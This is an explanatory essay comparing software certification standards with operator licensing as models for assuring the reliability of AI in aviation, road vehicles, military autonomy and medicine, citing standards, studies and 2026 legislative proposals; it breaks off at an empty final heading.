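# Whether reliability requirements for AI should follow those for human operators or those for software

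## Software standards, operator licences and the problem of undefined correct outputs

For artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose failure can injure or kill, reliability requirements set how rarely the system may fail and what evidence must show this before anyone relies on it. Aviation, road transport, nuclear power and medicine already have two traditions to draw on, one for equipment, including its software, and one for people. For equipment, an authority checks the product against written requirements and certifies it if it meets them. For people, an authority examines a pilot, driver, reactor operator or doctor, grants a licence for stated tasks, and can withdraw it later.

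In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe describes a clear division in conventional systems between hardware and software, which are certified, and human operators, who are licensed. A neural network that steers a car or advises a patient fits both categories. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Andrew Lohn (2020) asked whether AI is software or an operator. He wrote that it is literally software, but that people may use it for tasks they associate with operators. The answer matters because software certification depends on a specification, a written statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. For many of the tasks that developers now give to neural networks, nobody has managed to write one.

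### How an authority certifies software

Certification starts with hazards, well before anyone reads code. Engineers list what each function of an aircraft or car could do wrong and what would follow. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) points out that losing a function is often less harmful than having it work incorrectly or activate unintentionally.

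The more severe the consequence, the rarer the failure must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives figures for large aircraft. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. The figure is one in ten million for a hazardous failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew, and one in 100,000 for a major failure, which might add heavily to the crew's workload or cause some injuries.

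Severity also determines the grade of rigour required of the software. Most industries call this grade a safety integrity level, while aviation calls it a design assurance level and runs it from A at the top to E. Under the standard ISO 26262, carmakers score how bad the injury would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could keep control. In the scheme as Lohn reproduces it, a life-threatening failure in a situation cars meet all the time rates a B if a driver can simply control it, a C if control takes normal skill, and a D, the highest grade, if control is difficult or impossible. The grade therefore depends partly on the licensed driver, and Lohn expects some grades to rise as automation removes that driver.

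He also set the grades of several industries side by side, with the approximate failure rate that goes with each:

| Failures per hour (approximate) | Aviation | Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | General standard (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | – | – |
| 10⁻⁸ | – | D | 4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | B and C | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | – | A | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | – | 1 |
| 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | D | – | – |
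| above 10⁻³ | E | – | – |

IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry, has a second scale for equipment used only occasionally. It runs from one failure in ten uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

These equivalences are rough. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as plain failure rates does the standards a disservice, and offers the figures as order-of-magnitude guides. The automotive column needs particular care. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (2012) notes that ISO 26262, unlike IEC 61508, separates risk assessment from component failure rates, and counts this among the standard's strengths.

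Once they have a grade, the engineers write requirements and refine them until a programmer can build from them. In the strict form Goodloe gives, if a condition ψ is true when the system starts, the system must finish in a state where a second condition φ is true. Anyone who can write φ can also work out what counts as wrong behaviour. Goodloe calls requirements of this quality "actionable specifications". At every later stage of design, the developers must trace their work back to the requirements and the hazard analysis.

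To verify the most critical aircraft software, engineers must run tests that make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome. They derive these tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby explains that, besides ensuring thorough testing, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, since the tests would otherwise miss some branches. It also exposes code that doesn't correspond to any requirement, because no test reaches it.

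Manufacturers traditionally tested simple systems exhaustively. The FAA accepts that nobody can list every state of a complex system or run all the tests it would need, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work includes validating that the requirements are complete and correct, which is difficult for an AI component with an open-ended task.

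The scheme's levels carry failure rates, but the evidence required for them concerns correctness, and this mismatch affects any comparison with human operators. The aviation software guideline DO-178B lists 66 objectives for level A software, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. Its successor DO-178C, issued in 2012, mostly adds supplements. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can assure a lower rate of failure. DO-178C, as quoted by Lohn, warns that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Engineers can measure the rate at which worn parts fail across thousands of copies, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure only when an input exposes it.

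One answer, which Rushby takes from earlier work, is to ask how probable it is that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system has a flaw, and ask for enough random testing to show that the flaw would cause a failure with a probability below about one in a thousand. Aviation authorities assume that any flaw will cause a failure, and rely entirely on development evidence to show that the software is unlikely to have one. Rushby doubted that this evidence alone could justify a probability of one in a billion. Recorded incidents suggested to him that recent aircraft software failed perhaps once in ten million hours, or more often. He also found that essentially all failures of flight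 software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors, so the specification is the weak point even where engineers can write one.

The US Defense Department goes further and does not use a failure rate for individual software functions. Its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, describes determining such a rate as "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. Programmes instead decide how much analysis and testing software needs from the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has over the hardware. If an accident could kill someone and the software acts on its own with nobody able to step in, the developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For an equally severe accident, they may leave out the analysis of design and code if the software only supplies information for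 an operator's decisions and the operator does not have to act to prevent the accident. A manager who does not want to pay for the full analysis of the autonomous software must record the risk as high and prepare a formal case for accepting it.

### How an authority licenses an operator

A driver begins with a learner's permit, passes a written test and a practical one, and can lose the licence for driving badly or becoming unfit to drive. A licence to drive a car does not cover driving a bus. The candidate also takes the practical test in a vehicle that has been through its own approval. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) highlights this separate approval and suggests that a future process for AI could mirror it by certifying the hardware and software before assessing their use in a particular domain.

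Pilots and reactor operators face stricter requirements. Lohn notes that they need a minimum education and a minimum number of hours of supervised operation, and that their fitness for duty continues to be monitored. Goodloe also lists minimum ages, used as a proxy for maturity, and apprenticeships that can last years. Apprenticeships screen out candidates who cannot handle themselves in critical and seemingly chaotic situations, which a written examination would not do.

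*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) compares certifying a tool with certifying a person. A tool's certificate covers its operation within designated parameters and under proper care, and confirms that the manufacturer has taken the steps needed to avoid or minimise foreseeable risks. Certifying a person means examining whether they have the understanding and skill for the job, and the examination may continue for as long as they hold it.

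An examiner sees only a small sample of what the licence holder will later do. No one specifies the correct steering angle for every junction a learner driver might meet. Examiners take much of the rest for granted in any adult. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) likewise observes that some human capabilities are so universal, or so obvious when missing, that no licensing body tests for them.

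The process does not produce a failure rate either. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to flight crew errors. When a design's safety depends on the pilots noticing a fault and responding, specialists judge whether the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. If they are satisfied, they assume in the analysis that the pilots will respond. For a modern airliner's software, the FAA therefore has a target rate and indirect evidence, but it calculates no error rate for the crew.

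### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Lohn offers automatic braking as a case where conventional software works well. Suppose the car must brake when the distance to a stationary object ahead falls below vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration they can deliver. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the threshold is 35 metres, so the car should brake if the radar reads 34 metres but not if it reads 36. The formula gives the right output for every pair of speed and distance readings, so it can serve as a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether an observed output is acceptable.

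When the input is a camera image and the question is whether a pedestrian is in the road, a person can tell by looking at nearly every image, but nobody can turn that ability into a rule about pixel values. Goodloe similarly asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal, even though a developer may have many gigabytes of pictures. Developers instead supply examples, and training produces a network that sorts them. Testing the network on labelled images held back from training gives statistical evidence about similar images, but no precise account of how the network responds to something new. A neural network makes its decisions in use, after certification, whereas with the braking formula, as Lohn puts it, the designer has made them before the tests begin.

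A correct output is even harder to define for advice to a patient. A man with early prostate cancer may reasonably choose surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. The best choice depends on which risks and side effects he minds most, so two good doctors can recommend different options without either being wrong.

An underspecified task is one for which nobody can write down in advance the correct output for every input. Recognising pedestrians and advising patients both qualify, and the braking rule does not. But the label covers three situations that people often confuse, and they leave a tester with very different means:

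- Nobody knows the correct output. A patient's symptoms fit two diseases, no available test can tell them apart, and treatment has to start tonight. A panel of specialists cannot serve as the oracle, because they do not know either. A tester can ask whether the system made sensible use of the evidence, or wait for the outcome.
- Several outputs are acceptable. The man with prostate cancer is an example. A single answer key will not do, but a tester can check that the advice falls within the accepted range, and can reject outright any advice that ignores his other illnesses.
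- People know the correct output and cannot write it as a rule. This is the pedestrian. The oracle is a person looking at the image, and the tester can collect as many labelled examples as the budget allows.

Driving alone can involve all of them. A driving system has to recognise pedestrians and pick one of several safe paths around a parked van. In rare cases, it may face a collision in which nobody can say which way it should have swerved.

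Machine learning is not limited to underspecified tasks. Some developers use a neural network where a full specification exists, because it runs better. Goodloe mentions aircraft fuel management, where a learned system might need far less computing power than a conventional one. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) separates the question of what to require of a learned system from the question of how to establish that it meets those requirements. The second is difficult even when the requirements exist, because the system's logic comes from training and was not written by a programmer. Operator licensing might remedy missing requirements, but it is much less clear whether it would help with opaque logic.

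### The required level and the method of proof

A regulator who takes up Lohn's question has two choices to make. The first is the required level, which is how rarely the system must fail to be acceptable. The second is the method of proof, which is the kind of evidence the regulator will accept that the system reaches that level. The regulator does not have to take both from the same tradition, whether that is software standards or operator licensing.

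A road authority could require a driving system to cause no more injuries per kilometre than careful licensed drivers do, and ask for hazard analysis, traced requirements and coverage tests as evidence. This would combine the level of reliability expected of human operators with the kind of evidence expected for software. The authority could also do the opposite, allowing at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, the figure beside level D in the automotive column, but accepting a road test and a year of supervised driving as evidence. That would be too little evidence, because even a car that never stopped would log fewer than 9,000 hours in a year.

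For decades, aviation has taken its reliability target and its proof of meeting that target from different sources. Rushby gives two derivations of the one-in-a-billion figure. In the first, each of 100 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, so the fleet flies about ten million hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of about one in a billion per hour. The second derivation starts from an earlier generation of aircraft, with little software, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. Systems failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, and dividing that tenth among the same 100 conditions again gives one in a billion per hour. In this second derivation the target comes from a track record, much as a human baseline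 would. The proof comes from the development evidence that goes with levels A to E. The figure has not changed, although fleets have since grown into the thousands and fly far more hours.

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, says a draft third edition of IEC 61508 makes a related distinction clearer, between the integrity level that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" achieved. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft would also apply on its own to one class of AI software, and to a second class only together with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

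The traditions can also be combined earlier, when somebody has to decide what to require. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends looking at what a licensing process assesses in the humans who now do a job, and then considering how to assess the same things in an autonomous software system. The requirements then come from the operator's licence, but engineering methods can still be used to check them.

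There are three positions on how to combine these elements. Some people would license AI systems as operators. Because nobody can write complete requirements for such tasks, they argue, the authority should examine the system, let it gain experience under supervision, and withdraw permission if it performs badly. Others would keep to software standards, which Lohn considered more workable for the time being, and narrow the task or the conditions of use until engineers can write a specification and check it. A third group would base the required level of reliability on human performance and use engineering methods to show that a system meets it.

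## The case for licensing AI systems as operators

People who want to license AI systems as operators start from the weak point of software certification, which is that it needs a specification. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. An authority certifies a product by checking it against written requirements.
2. For many of the tasks that developers now give to AI systems, nobody can write complete requirements.
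3. People do the same tasks without complete requirements. Authorities approve them by examining a sample of their performance, supervising them while they gain experience, and widening their permissions as they show competence.
4. Authorities should therefore approve AI systems for these tasks in the same way.

Steps 1 and 2 show that an authority cannot approve a system for such a task by certification alone. Step 4 goes further by assuming that examination and supervision would work. An examiner who has watched a learner handle ten junctions can reasonably infer that the learner will handle the eleventh, because examiners have seen many people learn to drive. The argument holds only if a machine's performance on a sample predicts its performance elsewhere about as well as a person's does. The first three steps don't show this, so an authority could accept all three, conclude that it has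 no good way to approve the machine, and refuse.

The word "complete" in step 2 also matters, because engineers can specify part of a task even when they cannot specify all of it. Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian in pixel values can still require a car to stop at red lights and test whether it does. An authority could certify the part that engineers can specify and use licensing for the rest, and most of the detailed proposals do something like this. The argument concerns only how to demonstrate reliability and does not settle how much reliability to require.

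### Military origins

Military aviation met this problem early because it approves aircraft and pilots separately, and each approval relies on the other. Costello (2020) describes the US Navy's arrangement in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a doctoral thesis in aerospace engineering. When officials clear an aircraft for flight, they use engineering analysis to certify that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission in it. Qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer decides to trust the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. If software replaces the pilot, the aircraft's clearance rests on an assumption that no longer holds, and nobody has qualified the software to make the pilot's decisions.

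The Air Force had the same gap, since its testers have traditionally assumed a well-trained operator and evaluated only the system. Livermore and Leonard (2020) describe this practice in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a handbook for the 412th Test Wing.

In 2014 the Air Force Research Laboratory published *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, a year-long study by Clark, Kearns and colleagues of how to certify autonomous systems. They expected trust to pass from the human operator to complex software, and thought it would be daunting to quantify that trust and build a case for certification on it. Lohn cites their report when he calls licensing AI as an operator a promising direction of study, though not a near-term solution.

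A Pentagon working group stated the idea more plainly a year later, in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). It hoped that autonomous systems would one day build up precedents through past performance, "similar to case law", and that "training" would serve as a method of certification. The group wanted a change for several reasons. Testers cannot cover every situation a system might face, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the conditions and interactions involved. Developers were not writing verifiable requirements for autonomous systems. And existing automation had been approved partly because a human operator served as the "ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism".

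The comparison to case law is ambitious. A court follows a precedent when a judge decides that the new case resembles the old one in the respects that mattered. For an aircraft, someone would have to decide which past flights resemble the next one. The working group also did not rely on precedent alone, since its first goal was to develop better requirements, in mathematical form where possible.

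The comparison with hiring a person also appears in a patent filing, *System To Establish Trustworthiness Of Autonomous Agent*. Its claims describe software that tracks an agent's reputation, attaches certificates to its claimed skills, and supplies its pedigree, résumé, reviews and references. "Pedigree" there includes how developers designed and tested the agent. The Air Force laboratory funded the most detailed licensing proposal under a contract that also has the word in its title, "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems".

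### Evidence-based licensure

That proposal came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advises the Pentagon. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) use "license" in its everyday sense of an authority's permission to carry out certain activities in specified environments. They point out that a driver's license reflects enough assurance for its purpose, not proof beyond all doubt that the holder is dependable.

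Their process begins with a dependability claim, which states how the system must behave and in which contexts. Dependability covers security and mission success as well as safety. A broad claim depends on narrower ones. For instance, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles depends partly on the claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight.

Developers then collect evidence for each claim. Some of it concerns the product, such as test results, mathematical proofs about the code and the system's record in similar contexts, and some concerns the process that produced it. The developer's track record and earlier successful uses of a component, such as the part that plans the drone's movements, would also count. To score what they observe, testers need some standard of good behaviour, which the paper calls a normative oracle.

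The third element is an argument that connects the evidence to the claim and shows, preferably in numbers, how much confidence the evidence justifies. The claim, evidence and argument together make up a dependability case. It extends the safety case, which safety engineers have long used, to the other kinds of dependability. An authority certifies the individual cases and issues a licence if together they give enough confidence.

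The licence specifies the missions, the environments and the way people will use the system. It often covers a team of humans and machines. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) compares this to a car and its driver, where the car's approval for the road does not extend to off-road military operations.

Licensing continues after the system enters service. A system that learns will not keep behaving as it did in its tests, so Tate and colleagues propose retesting it at intervals or after particular events. For example, the authority might recall a unit if a runtime monitor detects a growing mismatch between the system's decisions and the standard. If the new tests support only a narrower licence, the operators may be able to reset the system to its original state, which is not possible with a pilot whose skills have declined.

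The authors illustrate the widening of permissions with a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. They suppose that weather proves to be the main difficulty during development. High winds push the drone off its intended path and spoil its estimates of its own speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority then issues licences in this order:

| Stage | Wind | Terrain |
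|---|---|---|
| First licence | Light | Flat |
| Next, as separate licences | Heavier | Flat |
| | Light | Obstructed |
| General licence | Any | Any |

A drone that wind pushes five metres off course over an open field comes to no harm, and one that holds its course in still air can pass between two buildings. But the same drift between buildings could cause a crash. Good records in wind and among obstacles separately do not show that the drone can handle both at once, so the authority has to examine the combination as well.

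A restricted licence can be useful in its own right. In one proposed example, a surveillance drone intended for all weathers, day and night, might first enter service only for daytime imaging in fair weather with little wind. Data from those flights would then count towards a wider licence, so developmental testing would in effect never end.

In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues model this on how Maryland licenses teenage drivers. For the first 151 days, a new driver there may not carry passengers under 18, apart from immediate family, without a qualified supervising driver. Maryland also limits driving between midnight and 5 a.m., and an accident or traffic offence restarts an 18-month provisional period. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that this structure took a long time to develop, through observation of many teenage drivers. Developers of autonomous systems would need to find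 equivalent checkpoints for many kinds of machine, without that history. The four-step argument assumes that competence on a sample shows general competence, but for these systems that inference still needs research.

### How much it borrows from software practice

Tate and colleagues would require much of the same evidence for licensing as for software certification, although the name suggests an alternative. They call for an explicit statement of safety and effectiveness requirements, formal methods, models of intended behaviour, a virtual test bed and runtime monitoring. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program has a given property in every state it can reach.

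This brings back the problem in step 2. The paper concedes that current practice does not usually produce requirements complete and unambiguous enough to generate its standards of behaviour automatically. The companion volume offers a partial solution. For a remotely controlled vehicle, the specification defines the response to each stimulus, while for an autonomous one it defines how the system should work out its response. Testers must then show both that the software correctly implements a route-planning method and that the method finds acceptable routes in all the conditions the licence covers.

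A sample specification for an imaginary self-driving lorry shows what such requirements might look like. The lorry must stop within a set distance of a red light. Its punctuality is measured as the predicted arrival time minus the actual one. It may drive only on federal and state roads, since it may rely on standard road signs, and only if each tyre's pressure is between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch. All of these requirements can be written without rules about pixels. The specification also requires the lorry to follow local traffic laws, but gives no measure for that.

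The companion volume's appendix on formal methods describes them as the only way to analyse future autonomous decision-making robustly, but reports that formal verification is intractable in many cases, even for small autonomous systems. For systems that keep learning, the appendix suggests converting everything the system has learned into a simpler model that existing tools could check, although no technique for doing so was available in 2016.

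Tate also wants more than a road test. If a vehicle hits a tree, he wants testers to be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not understand that trees are impassable, planned the wrong path, or chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse. He argues that an authority can trust a system in untested situations only by checking that it consistently acts "for the right reasons". This is a serious answer to why performance in a sample of situations should predict performance in others. However, it requires testers to see how the system reaches its decisions, which is difficult with a neural network.

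Evidence-based licensure therefore grants permission as operator licensing does, through limited and revocable privileges that can be expanded, but takes most of its method of proof from engineering. The two fit together reasonably well. But an authority that adopted the framework because it could not write requirements would still have to write many of them.

### Training a machine like a pilot

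Helms (2019), an Air Force test pilot, goes further towards treating the machine as a student, proposing in *How the Air Force Should Test Autonomous Vehicles, Part 2* that instructors train an autonomous aircraft through the same stages as a human pilot. The aircraft would first earn a safety licence to take off, fly and land. It would then learn to be a wingman by following simple rules on coordination. For example, an aircraft that helps to fight enemy aircraft would hold where it is told and stay 20 nautical miles to the side of any other aircraft. The human instructor would continue to decide when to act, since judging the right moment takes experience, and would hand this over later.

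Under this scheme, test pilots would be "more responsible for proving that machines can learn" than for proving that machines meet a requirement. Yet Helms exempts safety from this licensing approach. He would verify the safety rules by the same deterministic methods that the Air Force used for the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance, and leave only effectiveness in combat to training. He also warns that even years of reliable behaviour in one context do not make a system predictable in another, which limits how far an authority could widen a licence based on a good record.

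Livermore and Leonard make a "pilot training approach" one of their five principles for testing autonomy, and ask testers to adapt the training of human crews. They also describe a simple, predictable program that serves the same purpose as an instructor's second set of controls. It monitors the autonomous software during flight and switches the aircraft to a recovery controller if it detects a problem. The Air Force Test Pilot School has used this kind of protection on a modified F-16 and a Learjet so that unverified software could fly real aircraft. An instructor does much the same, but can also recognise trouble that nobody described in advance. The program relies on a boundary between safe and unsafe flight, which Livermore and Leonard admit is often blurry and hard to determine beforehand.

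Costello tested the approach in practice. He broke a pilot's task into basic requirements, specified the limits within which the aircraft could act autonomously, and used formal methods to develop a protocol to help programmers keep it within those limits. He then analysed flight-test data from an autonomous system performing a task that the Navy reserves for qualified pilots. The system completed the task under controlled conditions, but could not do so in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement.

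One system on one task cannot show that machines in general will fail in this way, and later systems may do better. But the result is directly relevant to the gap in the four-step argument, because an examiner who had watched only the controlled flights would have had good grounds to pass the system and would have been wrong about how it would perform elsewhere. Costello also studied what happens when an aircraft's sensors degrade and it loses awareness of its surroundings. In simulation, he demonstrated an objective measure of when that awareness is still adequate for the task. For a human pilot, an examiner judges this by opinion, so in this respect at least, the attempt to copy pilot qualification produced something more like an engineering requirement.

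### Dynamic certification

Some people would license medical AI as a practitioner, while another proposal more closely resembles drug approval. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that authorities keep a list of permitted combinations of use and context, and revise it as they learn more. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, which first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then broader ones as evidence of safety and efficacy accumulates. They do not think the agency's procedures would transfer directly to software, but cite them as proof that staged approval can work.

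The comparison also weakens step 1 of the licensing argument. Regulators can approve a drug based on trial results even if nobody fully understands how it works. They can therefore approve some products largely by sampling their performance, without treating them as operators.

Developers would begin by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand. These descriptions may be incomplete, and the developers can correct them at every stage. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or similar setting, where developers check that the modules behave as intended and build models for further tests. In transitional testing, the system runs in the real world under close control, and testers deliberately put it in hard situations to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system works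 under observation, restricted only to its permitted uses and contexts. Testers measure its reliability and also look for cases where it works exactly as designed but the design defines success differently from its users. A system can go back a stage at any time.

In the second stage, testers deliberately look for the machine's limits, whereas driving examiners do not try to make a candidate crash. Testers can do this in a simulator without risking anyone, and they learn more from it than they would from a sample of ordinary performance.

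The paper's example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. The drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and the hazard is that it lands on the robot. A Markov decision process models the drone's choices by listing the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. Some of the probabilities are unknowns that designers can fill in for different places and revise after tests.

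A much simpler calculation shows why the place matters. Let p be the chance that the drone loses its connection in any one step of a flight, n the number of steps, and q the chance that the robot is underneath when the drone comes down. Then:

P(hazard) = q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose that a flight has 100 steps and q is 2%. If p is 0.1% in a suburb, the drone lands on the robot in about one flight in 500. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, and if this raises p to 1% in a city, the figure rises to about one flight in 80. With numbers like these, which are only illustrative, an authority could reasonably permit the suburban flights and refuse the urban ones. The designers could also eliminate this particular hazard by having the drone come down only on rooftops, as the paper suggests for one version of the city, because q would then be zero.

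More recent advice from the Department of Defense also favours accumulated evidence. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends breaking down the mission and the system, testing repeatedly, combining the evidence and continuing to validate that the system is trustworthy. The guidebook also lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a remaining problem with black-box AI components.

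### Driving tests for automated vehicles

The most literal version of the proposal comes from self-driving cars. In September 2014, California law began requiring a permit to test one on public roads. Until then, as Kopytoff reported in *Will we need a learner's permit for self-driving cars?* (2014), an ordinary driver's licence had been enough. The permit was for the people running the tests and did not certify that the software could drive.

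In October 2015 Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, of the University of Michigan, proposed a licensing test for self-driving cars. As Degroat reported in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (2015), they observed that most human driving tests assess vision, knowledge of the rules, and the coordination needed to control a car. Self-driving cars would differ in sensors, maps and software between manufacturers, much as people differ, so each would need testing. They also questioned how well the cars of the time coped with bad weather, and whether they could recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line.

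Sivak did not think that the reasoning behind graduated licences applied to self-driving cars. A teenager who practises in easy conditions becomes a better driver in harder ones. In the University of Michigan's account, he argued that a car lacking the sensors or programs for a situation will not gain them by driving in other situations. He made an exception for a manufacturer confident in its car in all conditions except darkness and snow. It could obtain a provisional licence that excluded both, then upgrade the car and have it take an unrestricted test.

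A writer for Fortune (2015) noted that machine learning could change this, and developers can improve a neural network by training it on data from the road. But Sivak's objection concerns experience as practice, while evidence-based licensure uses experience mainly as evidence, from which the authority learns more about a system whose abilities may not have changed. An authority could therefore accept Sivak's point and still widen a licence after a year of good results, provided the new conditions call on the same abilities. If the developers have since retrained the network, the earlier record partly describes a system that no longer exists, and Tate and colleagues would test the network again.

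In 2016, US regulators interpreted the federal vehicle safety standards to treat Google's self-driving system as the "driver" of the design Google had described, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. The interpretation settled what "driver" meant in those standards for that vehicle, but it did not create an examination that the system had to pass.

In October 2024, the United States still had no national test for self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports an interview in which Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing autonomous vehicles, called on the federal government to develop one. Liu said that Europe and China already had basic tests by third parties, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves and investigated only after serious incidents.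 The test would require a vehicle to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and notice and yield to a small pedestrian crossing the road.

Liu described these as minimum standards and thought that any company ready for large-scale deployment should meet them easily. He accepted that no test could prevent every crash. Such a test would keep out a vehicle that regularly fails at basic manoeuvres, but it would provide very little evidence about one that drives well for months and then fails in rare circumstances. It is therefore useful as an entry requirement, but establishing the failure rate requires another method.

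He also expected that cities would resist the vehicles less, and the public would have more confidence in them, if the vehicles had passed a test. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues made this their main argument in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*, March 2026). They suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust in autonomous systems. This argument would apply even to a system whose requirements engineers had fully specified, since most people know what a driving test is and few could follow a safety case.

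Public trust is a legitimate aim for a regulator, but it is separate from reliability. People trust the human driving test partly because they know from experience what sort of driver usually passes it. If they extend that trust to machines before anyone has checked whether passing is as good a sign of safe driving in a machine as in a person, the test could make them more willing to accept a dangerous vehicle.

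## Proposals to license medical AI as a practitioner

In 2026, lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills to license companies that treat patients through AI. That year, Utah also let a company's software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and a bill before Congress proposed allowing AI systems to prescribe drugs.

US law already divides medicine much as it divides aviation. The states license doctors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text and can respond to almost any question, does things that fit both categories.

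### Why device clearance suits narrow tools

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. The manufacturer of a tool that picks out high-risk lung lesions, for example, can run it on scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain, then report the share of dangerous lesions it caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Because the tool does nothing else, those two figures give a hospital most of what it needs to know about the tool's accuracy.

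A language model can interpret laboratory results, suggest a dose of an antibiotic and answer a patient's questions. Suppose a developer lists 20 such functions, for ten groups of patients, at three levels of supervision. That makes 600 combinations, and good results in one are weak evidence of how the model will perform in many of the others. Doctors and patients will also think of uses not on the list.

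It can also be unclear whom the regulator should hold accountable. The device framework works best when one manufacturer makes the whole product, but Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, points out that one company may build a generative model, another may adapt it for medicine, and others may add plug-ins.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model as of April 2026. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and companies work hard to stay outside that definition. A generative model can therefore reach a clinic without FDA clearance or a licence.

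### Examinations, a residency and a scope of practice

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a proposal with Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra to license generative AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They accept that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch", so their model is often the supervised practitioner.

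In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Trang (2025) explains that developers would first seek a licence for the base model, which would have to reach a minimum level of performance on examinations in each area of practice. The system would then go through a "residency", a supervised pilot in accredited health systems with expertise in AI. There it would encounter missing records and patients who forget to mention a drug, problems that the tidy case histories in examinations leave out.

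The licence would in effect define an operating domain, listing the approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy, with guidance on how closely a clinician must supervise each function. Because it would limit an open-ended model to a list of tested uses, it may resemble a set of narrow clearances more than a doctor's licence, which in the United States covers medicine in general. A board might approve five of the 600 combinations above. The lung-lesion tool can't do anything outside its clearance, but a language model would still answer questions about the other 595 unless something stopped it, so the board would need evidence that the model stays within its scope.

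Each hospital would decide which licensed functions to allow, as it now decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform there. Its AI committee would vet the installation, track local quality measures, and withdraw permission for a function or switch the model off if results fell below a threshold.

Each year, the developer would retest the system on updated benchmarks for each competency and report its clinical performance to the board. Tate and colleagues, who propose a military version of licensing, would also require retesting after particular events. That seems safer for language models, because a developer can change a model several times a year.

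Digital licensing boards would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, demand a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Liability would shift from the supervising clinician and the institution to the developer as the system gained autonomy.

Ideally, a new federal board would oversee the licensing of medical AI. Penn LDI also describes a version that uses existing bodies, in which the FDA assesses systems before they reach the market and state medical boards handle discipline. Developers would then not have to apply to 50 separate authorities.

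The examinations, the residency, the local monitoring and the annual retests are all ways to show how reliable a system is. The framework leaves the boards to set the thresholds for how reliable it must be, so two boards could follow identical procedures and license systems of very different reliability.

### A median score and a licence that expires

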